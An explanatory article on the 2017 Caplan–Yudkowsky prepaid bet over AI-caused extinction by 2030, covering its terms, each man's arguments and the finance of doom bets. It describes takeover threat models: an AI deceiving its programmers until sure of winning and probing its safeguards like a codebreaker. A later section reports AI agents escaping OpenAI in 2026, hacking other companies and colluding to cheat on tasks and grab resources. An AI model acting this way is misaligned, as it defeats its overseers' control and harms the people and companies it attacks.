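# Bryan Caplan and Eliezer Yudkowsky's bet on whether AI ends the world by 2030

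## How the bet was made and what would settle it

In January 2017 the American economist Bryan Caplan paid $100 to Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher who had warned for years that advanced artificial intelligence could destroy humanity. Under their bet, which is still open, Yudkowsky will owe Caplan $200, adjusted for inflation, if AI outside human control has not ended the world before 1 January 2030.

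Caplan was 45 and a professor of economics at George Mason University. He had written since 2005 for EconLog, an economics blog that belongs to the online Library of Economics and Liberty (Caplan 2022, *A Fond Farewell to EconLog*). He often bet publicly against people who disagreed with him, and by 2017 he had not lost a bet. Yudkowsky was 37 and had never attended high school or college. He was a research fellow at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a small nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that he had founded. He had also founded LessWrong, an online forum about reasoning, and coined the term "friendly AI" for AI that would reliably serve human values.

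The bet involves two terms, artificial general intelligence (AGI) and nonaligned AI. AGI is AI that can do all the intellectual work humans can do, or more. Nonaligned AI is AI that is not under human control and pursues ends of little value to humans. When Caplan announced the bet on EconLog, he used an older name for nonaligned AI, "Unfriendly Artificial Intelligence", and called the worry about it fanciful.

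Someone who bets that the world will end can't collect their winnings if they are right. Caplan and Yudkowsky therefore made a prepaid doom bet, in which the optimist, who expects people to survive, pays at the start. The pessimist, who expects extinction, can spend that money while the world lasts, and pays back a larger sum if people are still alive on the agreed date.

### Where the idea came from

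Caplan presented the bet as a way to "bridge the gap and advance our knowledge". Yudkowsky gave a different account in a comment under the post on 17 January 2017. He wrote that he had lost two bets of several thousand dollars each in 2016, while Caplan kept winning his. Yudkowsky had bet that AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go program, would not win its match against the Korean champion Lee Sedol, and that Donald Trump would not win the presidency. Both times he had sided with the Good Judgment Project's superforecasters, who had unusually good forecasting records.

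Yudkowsky returned to the first of these losses in September 2021, during an online argument with the AI risk researchers Paul Christiano and Ajeya Cotra about how fast AI would advance. He recalled that superforecasters had given AlphaGo a 20% chance of winning and that he had not disagreed, though he grew nervous as the match approached and suggested that a friend buy out of a bet. His memory may be wrong, since the crowd on Good Judgment Open, a forecasting site open to anyone, gave AlphaGo about a 65% chance the day before the first game. Yudkowsky replies that he meant the superforecasters in particular.

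Caplan (2016) listed three bets he had won on that year's presidential election. He had bet against a Clinton victory, against the Libertarian candidate Gary Johnson reaching 5% of the popular vote, and against Trump conceding by the Saturday after the vote. Yudkowsky found the last win particularly impressive. It was probably less impressive than it sounds, because winning candidates don't concede and Trump's victory therefore settled both that bet and the one against Clinton.

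Yudkowsky jokingly concluded that if Caplan always wins his bets and Yudkowsky always loses his, Yudkowsky should bet on the thing he least wants to happen. So he asked Caplan to bet against him on whether nonaligned AGI would destroy the world before 2030, to "exploit" Caplan's tendency to win and his own tendency to lose. The terms required Caplan's announcement to mention that Yudkowsky strongly prefers the world to survive and is trying to use Caplan's powers to that end.

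Yudkowsky wrote that he had been "humorously imagining" what he could get out of Caplan's winning streak, and it seems safest to take him at his word. One reader, Kevin Dick, took the idea half seriously, guessing that Yudkowsky saw a tiny chance that Caplan's bets influence events, which would make the wager cheap insurance against an enormous loss. Another reader, the economist Scott Sumner, thought Yudkowsky may have hoped to publicize the danger.

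Yudkowsky also warned in his comment that the thinking behind the bet "does not necessarily represent a strong epistemic stance on my part", so the bet shouldn't be read as his considered estimate of the chance of doom by 2030. But he added that when he was wondering what favour to ask of Caplan's luck, his "System 1" (psychologists' name for fast, intuitive judgment) had settled on survival until 2030 as the most he could reasonably ask. That is a gut feeling and not a forecast, but it is a gloomy one, because he would have asked for a later date if he had felt at ease about the 2030s.

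Some accounts wrongly treat the bet as Yudkowsky's forecast of doom by 2030. Cotra made this mistake in the 2021 conversation when she cited the bet with Caplan as evidence that Yudkowsky had "strong timing predictions". Three minutes later she put his view at more than a two-thirds chance of doom by 2030, and Yudkowsky did not object. Rob Bensinger, who worked with him at MIRI, added a note to the transcript that Christiano and colleagues published that November, saying that the figure was not Yudkowsky's prediction and rested on a misunderstanding. Cotra has since confirmed that she inferred the figure from the bet and misread the odds.

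A reader with the username "entirelyuseless" commented on the EconLog post that they had made a similar bet with Yudkowsky in 2008. They paid him $10, and he agreed to pay back $1,000, adjusted for inflation, if someone creates a nonaligned superintelligent AI and the world survives. Caplan's terms are better for the optimist, because he collects even if nobody ever builds such an AI.

### The terms

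Yudkowsky wrote the terms as a first-person letter to Caplan and called the details part of a "semiformal understanding" between them. Caplan later republished the terms unchanged in *My End-of-the-World Bet with Eliezer Yudkowsky* on his current blog, Bet On It.

The terms required Caplan's $100 to reach Yudkowsky before 1 February 2017 for the bet to take effect. Caplan sent the money through PayPal before he published the post, so the bet has been in force since the day he announced it.

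The $200 that Yudkowsky may owe in return is adjusted for inflation using the US consumer price index (CPI). If prices rise by half between 2017 and 2030, he would owe $300. If the government retires or modifies the index, or if it has "gone totally bogus under the Trump administration" (Trump was about to take office), the two men will agree on another measure or ask a third party to decide. Yudkowsky also wrote down the purpose of these terms, which is that Caplan should get back twice what he put in and that nothing should make the sum ludicrously small or large. Stating the purpose helps because statisticians adjust the CPI's methods from time to time, and a pedant could call any such change a modification.

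The deadline is midnight Greenwich Mean Time at the start of 1 January 2030, which is 7 p.m. in Virginia and 4 p.m. in Berkeley on 31 December 2029.

The world has not ended by that moment if there are biological humans "running around on the surface of the Earth". Caplan (2026), in *Another End-of-the-World Bet*, called this the bet's central term when he made a second bet on the same terms with Greg Colbourn, who also expects AI to cause extinction. Yudkowsky set no minimum number of survivors and no conditions on how they live or who governs them.

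A second test covers the case in which nobody is left. What Yudkowsky cares about, as he explains in the terms, is the cosmic endowment: all the matter and energy in the universe that humanity's descendants could one day reach and use. He therefore counts the world as ended by nonaligned AGI when two conditions hold together:

- no biological humans remain on the surface of the Earth;
- because of an AGI outside human control, the vast bulk of the cosmic endowment is going to "events of little humane value".

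If it is ambiguous whether this has happened, a third party whom both men accept will judge, giving most weight to the fate of the endowment. But the rule about survivors comes first, so Caplan has "unambiguously won" as long as people who are not uploads (minds copied from brains into computers) walk the Earth, even if machines are taking the rest of the galaxy apart. Yudkowsky gave way here because he guessed that the survival of people on Earth is what Caplan predicts and cares about.

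The terms distinguish malice from loss of control. Caplan wins if someone who has an AGI under control deliberately uses it to end the world in a specific way, because the AGI did what its master wanted. He does not win if someone just builds an AGI and turns it loose, thinking it a great idea, because Yudkowsky would not count such a system as aligned. Yudkowsky added that an ending of this kind would not surprise him.

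The next clause deals with simulations. A sufficiently capable AGI might deceive people about what had happened to them, and some philosophers argue that we may already be living in a computer simulation. The loser could use either idea to dispute the result. Yudkowsky ruled out both arguments by specifying that the world counts as not ended if it looks as though we are all still on the surface of the Earth and nobody definitely knows of anything "AGI-ish" having happened. Read literally, the clause no longer applies once people know of an AGI, so Caplan would have to rely on the plain rule about biological humans, though Yudkowsky seems unlikely to press the point.

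If Caplan dies before the deadline, the money goes to whoever has the most credible claim to be his heir. If Yudkowsky dies, his main heir takes over the debt, but only after inheriting more than $200 of value from him. Yudkowsky did not index that threshold to inflation, so an heir could in principle owe more than the whole inheritance. He also set no date for payment after the deadline and put up no security. Ted Sanders, another reader, thought the bet's value depended most on whether the two men or their estates would remember it and bother to settle.

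### Who wins in which case

Several kinds of catastrophe that most people would call the end of the world leave Caplan the winner.

| What happens | Who wins | What decides it |
|---|---|---|
| AI kills most people, but some survive on the Earth's surface | Caplan | Biological humans remain |
| AI takes power and people live on | Caplan | Biological humans remain, whatever happens to the cosmic endowment |
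| A ruler uses an AGI to end the world on purpose | Caplan | The clause on deliberate use under human control |
| Someone builds an AGI and turns it loose, and it kills everyone and takes the cosmic endowment | Yudkowsky | The same clause: an AGI turned loose is not aligned |
| Nuclear war without AGI kills everyone | Caplan | Only an ending by nonaligned AI counts |
| Everyone becomes an upload | Unclear | The use of the cosmic endowment, with a third-party judge |
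| After an AGI takeover, people survive only in bunkers or off the Earth | Unclear | The words "surface of the Earth" |
| Nonaligned AGI kills everyone in 2031 | Caplan | The deadline |

The second row may be the hardest for a pessimist to accept. An AI could seize every government and start converting the solar system to its own purposes, so that by Yudkowsky's standards humanity has lost its future for good. Yudkowsky would still owe the money if the AI had not removed the people by midnight on the last day of 2029. He also owes the money in the last row, but by then Caplan should have had it for a year or more.

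The bet's wording is most open to dispute if humans are uploaded. With no biological humans on Earth, the first condition for an ending holds, so the outcome depends on the second. Caplan wins if people chose to become uploads and are putting the universe to good use, because the world has then not ended. If an AGI instead scanned everyone by force, stored the copies in a small part of the cosmic endowment and used the rest for itself, Yudkowsky wins. The result is unclear if the AGI answers to nobody but treats its uploads tolerably well, because Yudkowsky did not specify how much "humane value" is enough. A judge would have to decide.

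The bet's wording conflicts with its purpose if the only survivors are in a shelter under a mountain or a colony on Mars. Under the literal terms, they do not help Caplan because they are not on the surface of the Earth. But Yudkowsky wrote the rule to protect a prediction about people surviving, and these people would have survived.

The terms have other gaps that the table does not show. They don't define AGI, and Yudkowsky wrote "nonaligned AI" in the short version of the bet but "nonaligned AGI" in the details, which would matter if some lesser system killed everyone. He also did not address accidents under human control. For example, a general might have an AGI design a virus as a threat, and the virus might then escape and kill everybody. The clause on deliberate use would not apply, because nobody wanted the world to end. Caplan would probably win, because the definition of an ending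 requires an AGI outside human control, and this one was never turned loose. It is also unclear who wins if an AGI kills everyone and then breaks down, leaving the cosmic endowment unused rather than diverted.

These distinctions mostly matter little to Caplan. He saw the bet as mainly a wager that real interest rates, meaning yearly returns after inflation, would stay below 5.5%. In the 2017 post he also said he would happily have taken the same odds on the world ending from any cause, since he couldn't collect his winnings whatever the cause was. Under the bet's terms he would win if a nuclear war caused the extinction and lose if an escaped AGI did, but he wouldn't receive the $200 either way. Uploading is an exception, because both men might still exist in some form and be able to dispute the debt.

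## Why each man took his side

Ten months before the bet, Caplan and Yudkowsky argued on EconLog for about a week over whether AI could destroy the world. Both explained their reasons more fully there than when they made the bet.

### Caplan's test for feared disasters

Caplan started the argument in late March 2016 with a post on Econlib, the site that hosts EconLog. The post was about feared disasters in general, and AI was only one example. He named five forces that had done enormous good "so far": industrialization, population growth, computers, nuclear physics and immigration. A gloomy person can imagine any of them ending badly. Nuclear physics could lead to all-out war, for instance, and computers could lead to "the Terminator scenario". Caplan thought most people pick a few of these nightmares to take seriously on ideological grounds and dismiss the rest as silly. He proposed to estimate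 the odds as a superforecaster would, in three steps:

1. Start from the base rate, meaning how often events of this kind have happened before. Caplan argued that true disasters must be extremely rare, because otherwise humanity would be extinct or back in the Stone Age, and nobody gets lucky "a million times in a row".
2. Look at how long the good run has lasted. Centuries of success should count heavily.
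3. Look at how long people have predicted doom from the same source. If they have done so since 1750, they are probably prone to paranoia about it. A fear that first appeared ten years ago deserves more attention.

Caplan was "eager to bet" people who fear every disaster equally, but had nothing more to say to them. He asked everyone else why they find the disasters they worry about so much more compelling than the rest. A reader called Chris laughed at the offer because a dead winner can't collect. Prepayment later solved that problem.

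Other readers attacked the method within a day. One, called Koenfucius, pointed out that only survivors can look back on a record of survival. Many civilizations on other planets may have destroyed themselves without people on Earth knowing, so "we simply don't know the base rate". This objection is especially strong against extinction forecasts, because an extinction leaves nobody to count it, while historians can count plagues that kill a third of a continent because witnesses survive.

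Koenfucius also objected that the power to cause such disasters is recent. People ten generations ago could not have wiped out humanity, so almost none of Caplan's million escapes depended on luck. The relevant record is much shorter, mostly the decades since the invention of nuclear weapons, and it includes some close calls.

Caplan did not work through his three steps for AI. The second would have helped him little, since computers were about 70 years old and AGI did not exist. The third looks more helpful, because writers have imagined machines turning on their makers for well over a century. But another reader, Daniel Klein, took an example from Adam Smith that shows the difficulty. Hardly five years went by in England without a book or pamphlet announcing the nation's decline, even as the country grew richer. That growth proved the predictions wrong, whereas fears of AGI had not yet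 been tested because nobody had built one. Caplan's method therefore supports a general suspicion of doom forecasts, but it can't be used to estimate the probability of this one.

### Yudkowsky's four claims

Yudkowsky answered on 29 March by asking which of four statements Caplan denied. In plain words they are:

- **Intelligence can serve any goal.** An AI does not become kind by becoming clever, and a mind can understand what is right without wanting to do it. AI researchers call this the orthogonality thesis.
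- **Most goals make humans an obstacle.** Yudkowsky's example is a paperclip maximizer, an AI that wants only to make paperclips. It doesn't hate people, but it can use their atoms. It would also want to improve itself, gain resources and persuade its programmers that it is friendly until it is almost certain of winning. The technical name is instrumental convergence.
- **Capability may jump.** AIs could improve very rapidly, or end up far ahead of everyone else, or both.
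- **The default is therefore dangerous.** Unless people solve the problem beforehand, AGI will do harm and will have the power to do a great deal of it.

The orthogonality thesis comes first in Yudkowsky's argument, but it establishes only that a brilliant AI could have terrible goals, which few people would deny. It doesn't establish how likely that is, so Yudkowsky also needed a reason to think that developers would fail to give an AI good goals. He offered three comparisons.

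Yudkowsky compared aligning a superhuman AI, meaning getting it to pursue what people want, to launching a rocket. The hard part of a launch is keeping the rocket from exploding. Its parts undergo far greater stress than those of a bridge, so building one takes more care. He likewise expected superhuman intelligence to break machine learning methods that work well on weaker systems.

Yudkowsky feared that if an AI's error-correction mechanism was itself faulty, the AI could prevent anyone from repairing it. A space probe to Neptune carries a similar risk. It has to work the first time, because engineers can't reproduce the whole journey on Earth or fetch the probe back after launch. They can send it new software, but only if its antenna still works.

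Yudkowsky's third comparison, which he thought the most important, was with cryptography. A misaligned AI might search for holes in its safety measures as a codebreaker searches for holes in a cipher, a problem that engineers don't face when they send a space probe to Neptune. Anyone can invent a code that they can't break themselves, so a developer's confidence in a safety measure is poor evidence that it will hold.

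Yudkowsky added that the people who said they were building AGI put less effort into finding flaws than engineers did into double-checking an ordinary bridge. If nothing changed, he expected self-replicating probes to spread from where Earth used to be at nearly the speed of light and turn every reachable galaxy into something worthless.

Yudkowsky then answered Caplan's "so far" by saying that if astronomers saw a giant asteroid heading for Earth, nobody would expect gravity to change to preserve the trend of rising living standards. He called the trend a surface generalization and the law of gravity a deep one, and argued that people should trust the deep one when the two conflict. He also pointed out that every year for centuries had been numbered below 2017, yet he still expected the next one to be 2017.

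This also answered Caplan's question about why Yudkowsky feared some things and not others. Yudkowsky did not worry about immigration because he knew of no mechanism by which it would destroy the future by default, so he would have to learn something very surprising before he feared it. He did have such a mechanism for AGI, and he would need to learn something new to expect a good outcome, such as that alignment was much easier than it looked. He granted that this "wouldn't be extremely surprising".

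The asteroid comparison is a good argument against Caplan's method, since a good track record is useless once someone has calculated a collision course, but it is a weaker argument about AI. Astronomers have checked the law of gravity against thousands of objects, whereas nobody had observed an AGI. Yudkowsky partly conceded this when he wrote that for many people the laws governing AGI would not feel as crisp as gravity, and should not. Someone who only half trusts Yudkowsky's four claims has good reason to give Caplan's base rates some weight.

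### What Caplan granted and what he denied

Caplan went through the claims one at a time. He agreed that AIs are not "automatically nice" but found the rest of the first claim too full of jargon to judge. He answered the second with only the word "Agree". That was a large concession, because the second claim includes an AI that deceives its programmers until it is ready to strike.

Caplan rejected the third claim, "at least in spirit". He thought the economist Robin Hanson, his colleague at George Mason, had won a long debate with Yudkowsky about "foom", the idea that an AI could improve itself so fast that it overtakes everyone else almost immediately. Caplan wrote that he would be grateful to have self-driving cars by the time his younger son could drive, ten years later. He also complained that the claim was only about a "possibility", which is hard to deny about anything, and wished that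 Yudkowsky had given a probability and a time frame.

Caplan was more sceptical than Hanson. In a 2013 post on Econlib, he agreed that superintelligence would arrive gradually and in many places, if it arrived at all, but was surprised that Hanson found it plausible. He summed up his attitude as "I'll believe it when I see it" and gave two reasons for doubt. Clever people do not get steadily cleverer, even when they devote their lives to studying intelligence, and processes that feed on themselves eventually level off.

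A reader, jsalvatier, pointed out a weakness in each reason at the time. A program with access to its source code can rewrite itself in a way that people can't rewrite their brains. And even if self-improvement levels off, it could do so far beyond human ability. Another reader mentioned chess, where cheap software already played at a rating above 3000 while the best grandmasters had reached about 2800.

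Caplan also rejected the fourth claim. He called "not automatically nice" a flimsy reason to worry, since no species, including humans, is automatically nice. He argued that Yudkowsky's conclusion required a stronger first claim, that AIs have "a non-trivial chance of being dangerously un-nice". He found this plausible, but only because he expected governments to build such AIs on purpose, and that scared him no more than existing nasty governments did. Because human error and passion have played such a large part in nuclear politics, a greater role for AI made him slightly less worried.

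He was right that the argument needs the stronger premise, but he may already have granted most of it. A reader named John noted that the second claim seems to imply that people could easily make a dangerous AI by accident, so no malevolent government is needed. Another reader, roystgnr, pointed out that every large computer program has had bugs.

Yudkowsky pressed the same point in a comment on 30 March. He asked which of three things kept Caplan from worrying:

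- a paperclip maximizer would not be dangerous even if it were smarter than humans;
- one of roughly human intelligence would not be dangerous, and such AIs will not become much smarter;
- nobody is likely to build an AI that bad, unless a government does it deliberately.

Caplan did not reply in the thread. The closest he came to an answer was a statement to the news site Vox, which Scott Sumner quoted on Econlib in March 2017, two months after the bet. Caplan compared AI to domesticated animals, which serve their owners, and called it "no more scary than the human beings behind it". He described scenarios in which AI turns on mankind as "just paranoid". This amounts to the third option, with some support from the second.

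Sumner was not reassured, because some people are very scary. The threat of retaliation can deter even the North Korean government, but not a lone fanatic who wants to save the planet by getting rid of people. This is a good reason to fear AI, but not to take Yudkowsky's side of the bet, because deliberate misuse counts as a win for Caplan. Caplan's argument that an AI won't escape its makers' control rests mostly on his belief that AI will do what its designers intend.

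### Yudkowsky on timing

In the same comment, Yudkowsky accepted that only probabilities matter, but he was reluctant to attach dates to them. He called timing the hardest thing to forecast about AGI and said that nobody else had good knowledge of it either. His example was the physicist Enrico Fermi, who estimated that useful nuclear power was 50 years away, two years before he oversaw the first working reactor.

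Yudkowsky wrote in 2016 that with "a gun to my head" he seemed to be planning for a horizon of 8 to 40 years, or 2024 to 2056. The limits partly reflected what was useful to him, since he could accomplish very little in under 8 years and would have time to make new plans if AGI took longer than 40. The range is a loose guide to his beliefs, but it fits poorly with the idea that he expected doom by 2030. If the probability is spread evenly over the range, less than a fifth of it falls before the bet's deadline.

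Yudkowsky was more definite about the order of events. He would be "pretty shocked" if life were still going on as normal two years after an AGI could pass a "no-holds-barred" Turing test, in which a machine must pass for human through an hour of questions on anything that conversation can test. He would even be shocked if such a machine appeared before the end of the world, because he thought an AI would need to be well beyond human ability to imitate a human that perfectly.

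### Caplan after GPT-4

In January 2023, Caplan tested his approach again, this time on AI's abilities. Alex Tabarrok, another George Mason economist, had assured him that AI could already outdo most of their students. Barnett recounts in *GPT-4 takes Bryan Caplan's midterm and gets an A* that Caplan gave ChatGPT his latest labor economics exam, and it scored 31 out of 100, a D.

In *AI Bet!*, Caplan (2023) estimated that at least 95% of new technologies "grossly" overpromise and underdeliver, and he thought enthusiasm for AI looked like mass hysteria. Matthew Barnett, then a researcher at Epoch AI, which studies trends in AI, disagreed and bet him $500. By 30 January 2029, Caplan must give his six most recent midterm exams to an AI of Barnett's choice and grade its answers as he would a student's. Barnett wins if the AI gets an A on at least five exams. If he thinks an exam is flawed or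 the grading unfair, he can appeal to Tabarrok.

OpenAI released GPT-4 that March, and a reader gave it the same labor economics exam. In *GPT Retakes My Midterm and Gets an A*, Caplan scored it 73 out of 100, which would have been the fourth-highest score in the class. He had expected a C that year, a B within three years and an even chance of an A by 2029. "Base rates have clearly failed me," he wrote. He first suspected that GPT-4 had learned the answers from his blog, so he tested it on an exam for a new course, which had no earlier exams it could have seen. On 3 April, he reported in *GPT-4 Takes a New Midterm and Gets an A* that it had beaten every student. In 2013 he had said he would believe it when he saw it, and he now compared himself to doubting Thomas, who believed in the resurrection only after touching the wounds.

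Caplan did not concede his bet with Barnett, because he still gave himself a 10–15% chance of winning by luck and inflation was shrinking what he would owe. The bet runs until 2029, but he will very probably lose it, since Barnett can choose from models far stronger than GPT-4.

A reader of the original announcement had pointed out the flaw in Caplan's reasoning, which is that someone who always predicts that a new technology will disappoint will be right at least 95% of the time but will miss every one that transforms the world. His three steps for disasters have the same weakness, since a method that always predicts survival will look excellent until the one time it fails. But the exam result is evidence about how fast AI improves, and someone can be badly wrong about that and still be right that AI will stay under control.

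In *My Feast-or-Famine AI Bet with Holden Karnofsky*, about a later bet on world economic output up to 2044, Caplan predicted that AI would be like electricity or the internet and take decades to have its full effect. When he made his second doom bet in 2026, he acknowledged that AI had developed much faster since 2017 than most people expected, but he dismissed the prospect of extinction with "Bah!"

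### Yudkowsky since 2025

Yudkowsky has become more certain about the outcome but has stayed vague about the date. In 2016, a good outcome would not have extremely surprised him. In September 2025, he and Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a bestseller about superhuman AI whose title leaves little room for a good outcome and gives no date.

*The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025) is a little more specific about timing. Yudkowsky and Soares helped write this introduction to the danger, which MIRI first published that February. They would not rule out AI more capable than any human within a year or two, and would be "moderately surprised" if it were still two decades away. They expect human extinction if researchers build it with anything like current methods. Someone could hold all of these views and still think Caplan will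 probably collect in 2030.

On the book's first anniversary, Yudkowsky, So8res and Sabien gave away 1,000 electronic copies "in celebration of still being alive and fighting" (*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, 2026; So8res is Soares's username). *Ex–Google engineer Nate Soares hasn't added to his 401(k) in a decade* (Gioino, 2026) reports that in October Soares put the odds that humanity has less than ten years left at better than even. Those ten years end in 2036, six years after the bet's deadline, and Soares was speaking for himself.

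### The expectations of 2016 today

Caplan's remark about cars has proved fairly accurate. His son should be about old enough to drive by now. Driverless taxis carry passengers in several American cities, but most people who want to travel by car still have to learn to drive. Caplan was much less accurate about AI that works with language, as he admitted.

There is also evidence against Caplan's belief that AIs turn nasty only when someone wants them to. Yudkowsky and colleagues describe how AI agents broke loose inside OpenAI in May 2026, reached the internet and by July were hacking other companies. Groups of agents worked together to cheat on tasks and acquire resources, which OpenAI did not build them to do. The behavior resembles what Yudkowsky predicts in his second claim, though it came nowhere near causing extinction. It suggests that Caplan was wrong to treat malicious governments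 as the only likely source of dangerous AI.

Yudkowsky's remark about the Turing test also looks wrong now, at least in spirit. Machines have been able to talk fluently about almost any subject for several years, and the world hasn't ended. He could fairly answer that he meant a much harder test than a casual chat, one in which experts could probe every human ability. But he expected an AI to be far beyond humans before it could pass for one, and his view left little room for a long period in which AI was brilliant at some things and poor at others.

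The claim about a sudden jump is still unresolved, and it matters most for a bet that ends in 2030. Progress has been much faster than Caplan expected, but so far it has come in steps and from several competing companies, which is closer to Hanson's picture than to foom. Patel (2026) argues in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* that automated AI research will produce systems at least as good as the best human experts in every field by 2030, and perhaps as early as 2027. Tadepalli (2026) replies in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027* that faster AI research is not evidence that superintelligence is imminent, because progress in other fields may depend on data that takes time to collect.

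The researchers Ege Erdil and Daniel Kokotajlo, who debated the question in November 2026, disagreed less than Caplan and Yudkowsky had. Erdil gave about a 20% chance, and Kokotajlo more than 50%, that an intelligence explosion will produce AIs more competent than any human expert before 2029 (Patel, 2026, *AI researchers debate what we should do next*). Even 20% is high for something that Caplan in 2016 saw "no reason to believe" was plausible. But both forecasts are about what AI will be able to do, and Yudkowsky wins only if AI also kills everyone by the bet's deadline.

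## What the price says about the chance of doom

Caplan gave Yudkowsky $100 almost 13 years before he can collect $200 in return, so compensation for the wait may account for most or even all of the price. If both payments fell on the same day, the same amounts would make an even bet on whether AI ends the world.

The wait is unavoidable, because even a pessimist who is certain of doom should refuse an ordinary bet settled in 2030, whatever the odds. He would have to pay if people survived and would gain nothing if they didn't.

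### The break-even chance of doom

Money that doubles in 13 years grows by about 5.5% a year. Because the $200 is CPI-adjusted, Caplan would earn that much after inflation. He saw the bet mainly as a wager on real interest rates, because if he could get the same real return elsewhere, he could double his money without Yudkowsky. He thought real rates that high were very unlikely, but still "vastly more likely than Eliezer's doomsday scenario".

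The sum is different for a pessimist who spends the $100 straight away. Let *p* be the chance he gives to doom before the deadline, and let *r* be the yearly rate at which he discounts the future, so that a dollar next year is worth 1 ÷ (1 + *r*) dollars to him today. He expects to repay $200 with probability 1 − *p*, so he breaks even when

100 = (1 − *p*) × 200 ÷ (1 + *r*)¹³

or, rearranged,

*p* = 1 − (1 + *r*)¹³ ÷ 2.

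If Yudkowsky values future money as much as present money, the bet is worth taking only if he thinks doom is at least 50% likely. At a discount rate of 2% the threshold is about 35%, and at 4% it is about 17%. Near 5.5% it falls to zero, and he should take the $100 even if he is sure he will have to repay it. All of these discount rates are ordinary, and Yudkowsky never said which was his, so we can infer very little from his acceptance about how likely he thought doom was.

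We can learn even less about the chance of doom from Caplan's side of the bet. He could have invested the $100 instead, but he would lose that investment too if AI killed everyone, so he can ignore doom and compare returns. If Yudkowsky is sure to pay, the $200 was worth about $155 in 2017 at a real discount rate of 2%, and about $120 at 4%. Shares would have come closer to matching the bet. Global stocks returned about 5% a year after inflation from 1900 to 2022, and at that rate $100 grows to $189 in 13 years. The bet returns $11 more than that, before any allowance for the chance that Yudkowsky doesn't pay.

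In actual dollars, Yudkowsky will owe $200 multiplied by the price index at settlement and divided by the index at the start. That is about $259 if inflation averages 2% over the 13 years and about $294 if it averages 3%. The terms don't name a starting month. January 2017 is the natural choice because Caplan paid then, but the choice hardly matters, since a 1% difference in the index changes the debt by about $2 in 2017 money.

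### The loan objection

Scott Sumner commented on Caplan's announcement, "How is this different from any other loan?" He pointed out that he won't have to pay back his mortgage either if the world ends.

In money terms he was right. Suppose Yudkowsky could have borrowed $100 from somebody else at a real interest rate *i*, with nothing to pay until 2030. He would then expect to repay:

- on the bet, (1 − *p*) × $200;
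- on the loan, (1 − *p*) × $100 × (1 + *i*)¹³.

The factor 1 − *p* appears in both lines, so it cancels out. The bet is cheaper than the loan if *i* is above about 5.5% and more expensive if *i* is below it, whether Yudkowsky thinks the chance of doom is 1% or 90%. A pessimist who can borrow at 3% would therefore do better with a bank loan, while an optimist who can't borrow for less than 9% would do better taking Caplan's money.

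A LessWrong user made the same comparison in 2022 with a 6% loan and concluded that the two were nearly the same, since the borrower would repay $213 after 13 years on the loan and $200 on the bet. This made the bet look better for the borrower than it was, because inflation reduces the real value of an ordinary loan but not of a CPI-adjusted debt. With 2% inflation, the loan repayment would be only about $165 in 2017 money. The user emailed Caplan about the problem, and Caplan replied that he knew all this and that these were just the best odds he could get.

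The comparison assumes an unsecured loan with no payments for 13 years, which few lenders will offer. Most want monthly instalments, and a pessimist would have to pay many of those before the world ends. The chance of doom then no longer cancels out exactly, and the bet looks somewhat better to him than a bank loan at the same rate. Someone who can't borrow at all is choosing between the bet and nothing, so the break-even formula applies.

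Caplan uses the loan objection against the pessimists. When he announced his second doom bet, he said he had never met a pessimist who claimed to be "massively borrowing" to enjoy the final years, which he thinks they would obviously do if they took their view seriously.

If many people borrowed this way, interest rates would rise for everyone. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish use this idea to argue that, because real rates on bonds are low, markets are "decisively rejecting" the prospect of transformative AI within ten years. Anyone who thinks the markets are wrong can borrow cheaply and spend the money on AI safety, or bet that rates will rise.

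Yudkowsky agreed that someone who knew for certain that the world would end in 2030 should stop saving for retirement, but he denied that they could profit from that knowledge in the bond market. A trader profits by acting early on an opinion that other traders later adopt. Yudkowsky did not expect most traders to believe in doom even shortly before it happened, and afterwards nobody would be left to pay out. He concluded that bond prices reflect what traders expect other traders to believe in a few years, rather than whether anyone will be alive.

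This is a good reply if the end comes suddenly. It is weaker if AI first speeds up economic growth for several years, as one of his critics thought likely, because rates would then probably rise while traders were still alive to profit. If AI stays under control and sets off a boom, real rates could also rise above 5.5%, in which case Caplan would win the bet but earn less than he would have by lending his money to someone else.

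### Default and locked-up money

Caplan can also lose his money if the world survives but Yudkowsky doesn't pay. A reader called Sam told him to include this credit risk in the calculation, and suggested that it was connected to how firmly Yudkowsky believed in the danger from AGI.

A 90% chance that Yudkowsky pays if the world survives would lower Caplan's expected return from 5.5% to about 4.6% a year. An 80% chance would lower it to 3.7%, and at 50% Caplan could expect only his original $100 back. Yudkowsky seems unlikely to refuse to pay, since he is well known and the sum is small.

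The risk of default is serious when the sums are large. The more sincerely a pessimist believes that doom is almost certain, the riskier it is to lend to him, because he may spend everything now and worry about his reputation only if people survive.

The obvious remedy, making the pessimist set the repayment aside, removes his financial reason to bet. If he receives $100 and has to lock up $200, he has $100 less to spend than if he had refused the bet. He is still $100 down if the world survives and he hands over the $200, and if it ends, he has been poorer in his last years for nothing. Yudkowsky told Greg Colbourn, who has taken the pessimist's side in several prepaid doom bets, that such a bet brings no financial gain to somebody who locks up the money he may have to pay back.

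Investing the locked-up money doesn't help much. To have an inflation-adjusted $200 in 2030, a pessimist in January 2017 had to set aside about $155 at a 2% real return or $120 at 4%, both more than Caplan gave him. He comes out ahead only if he earns more than 5.5%, and that is true whether or not he believes in doom.

The pessimist can avoid setting money aside by paying out of later earnings. One proposal would settle the bet on the deadline but give the loser another year to pay. Yudkowsky's terms have much the same effect because they set no date for payment. This works well for $200, which most people in rich countries can earn within days, but badly for $200,000. Whatever the size of the bet, the optimist has to trust the pessimist to pay.

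### Yudkowsky's bets of 2008 and 2012

*Bets Registry* (gwern, Yudkowsky and colleagues) records that Yudkowsky had taken money on similar terms before. In a 2008 bet with no deadline, he received $10 and has to pay $1,000 only if someone builds a nonaligned superintelligent AI and the world survives.

If we ignore the wait, Yudkowsky breaks even at a 1% chance that both things happen. The loan objection has less force here, because survival alone does not oblige him to pay. Suppose the bet comes due in 2030. A $10 loan at a real rate of 4% would by then have grown to about $24. He would repay neither debt if everyone were dead, so the chance of doom cancels out as before. The bet is cheaper than the loan if the chance that such an AI exists, given that people are alive, is below about 2.4%.

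The price of the 2008 bet is therefore some evidence about AI. It fits Yudkowsky's central claim that people would not survive a superintelligence built without care for its goals. It would also fit a belief that nobody will build one for a very long time. And $10 is a small sum to base a conclusion on.

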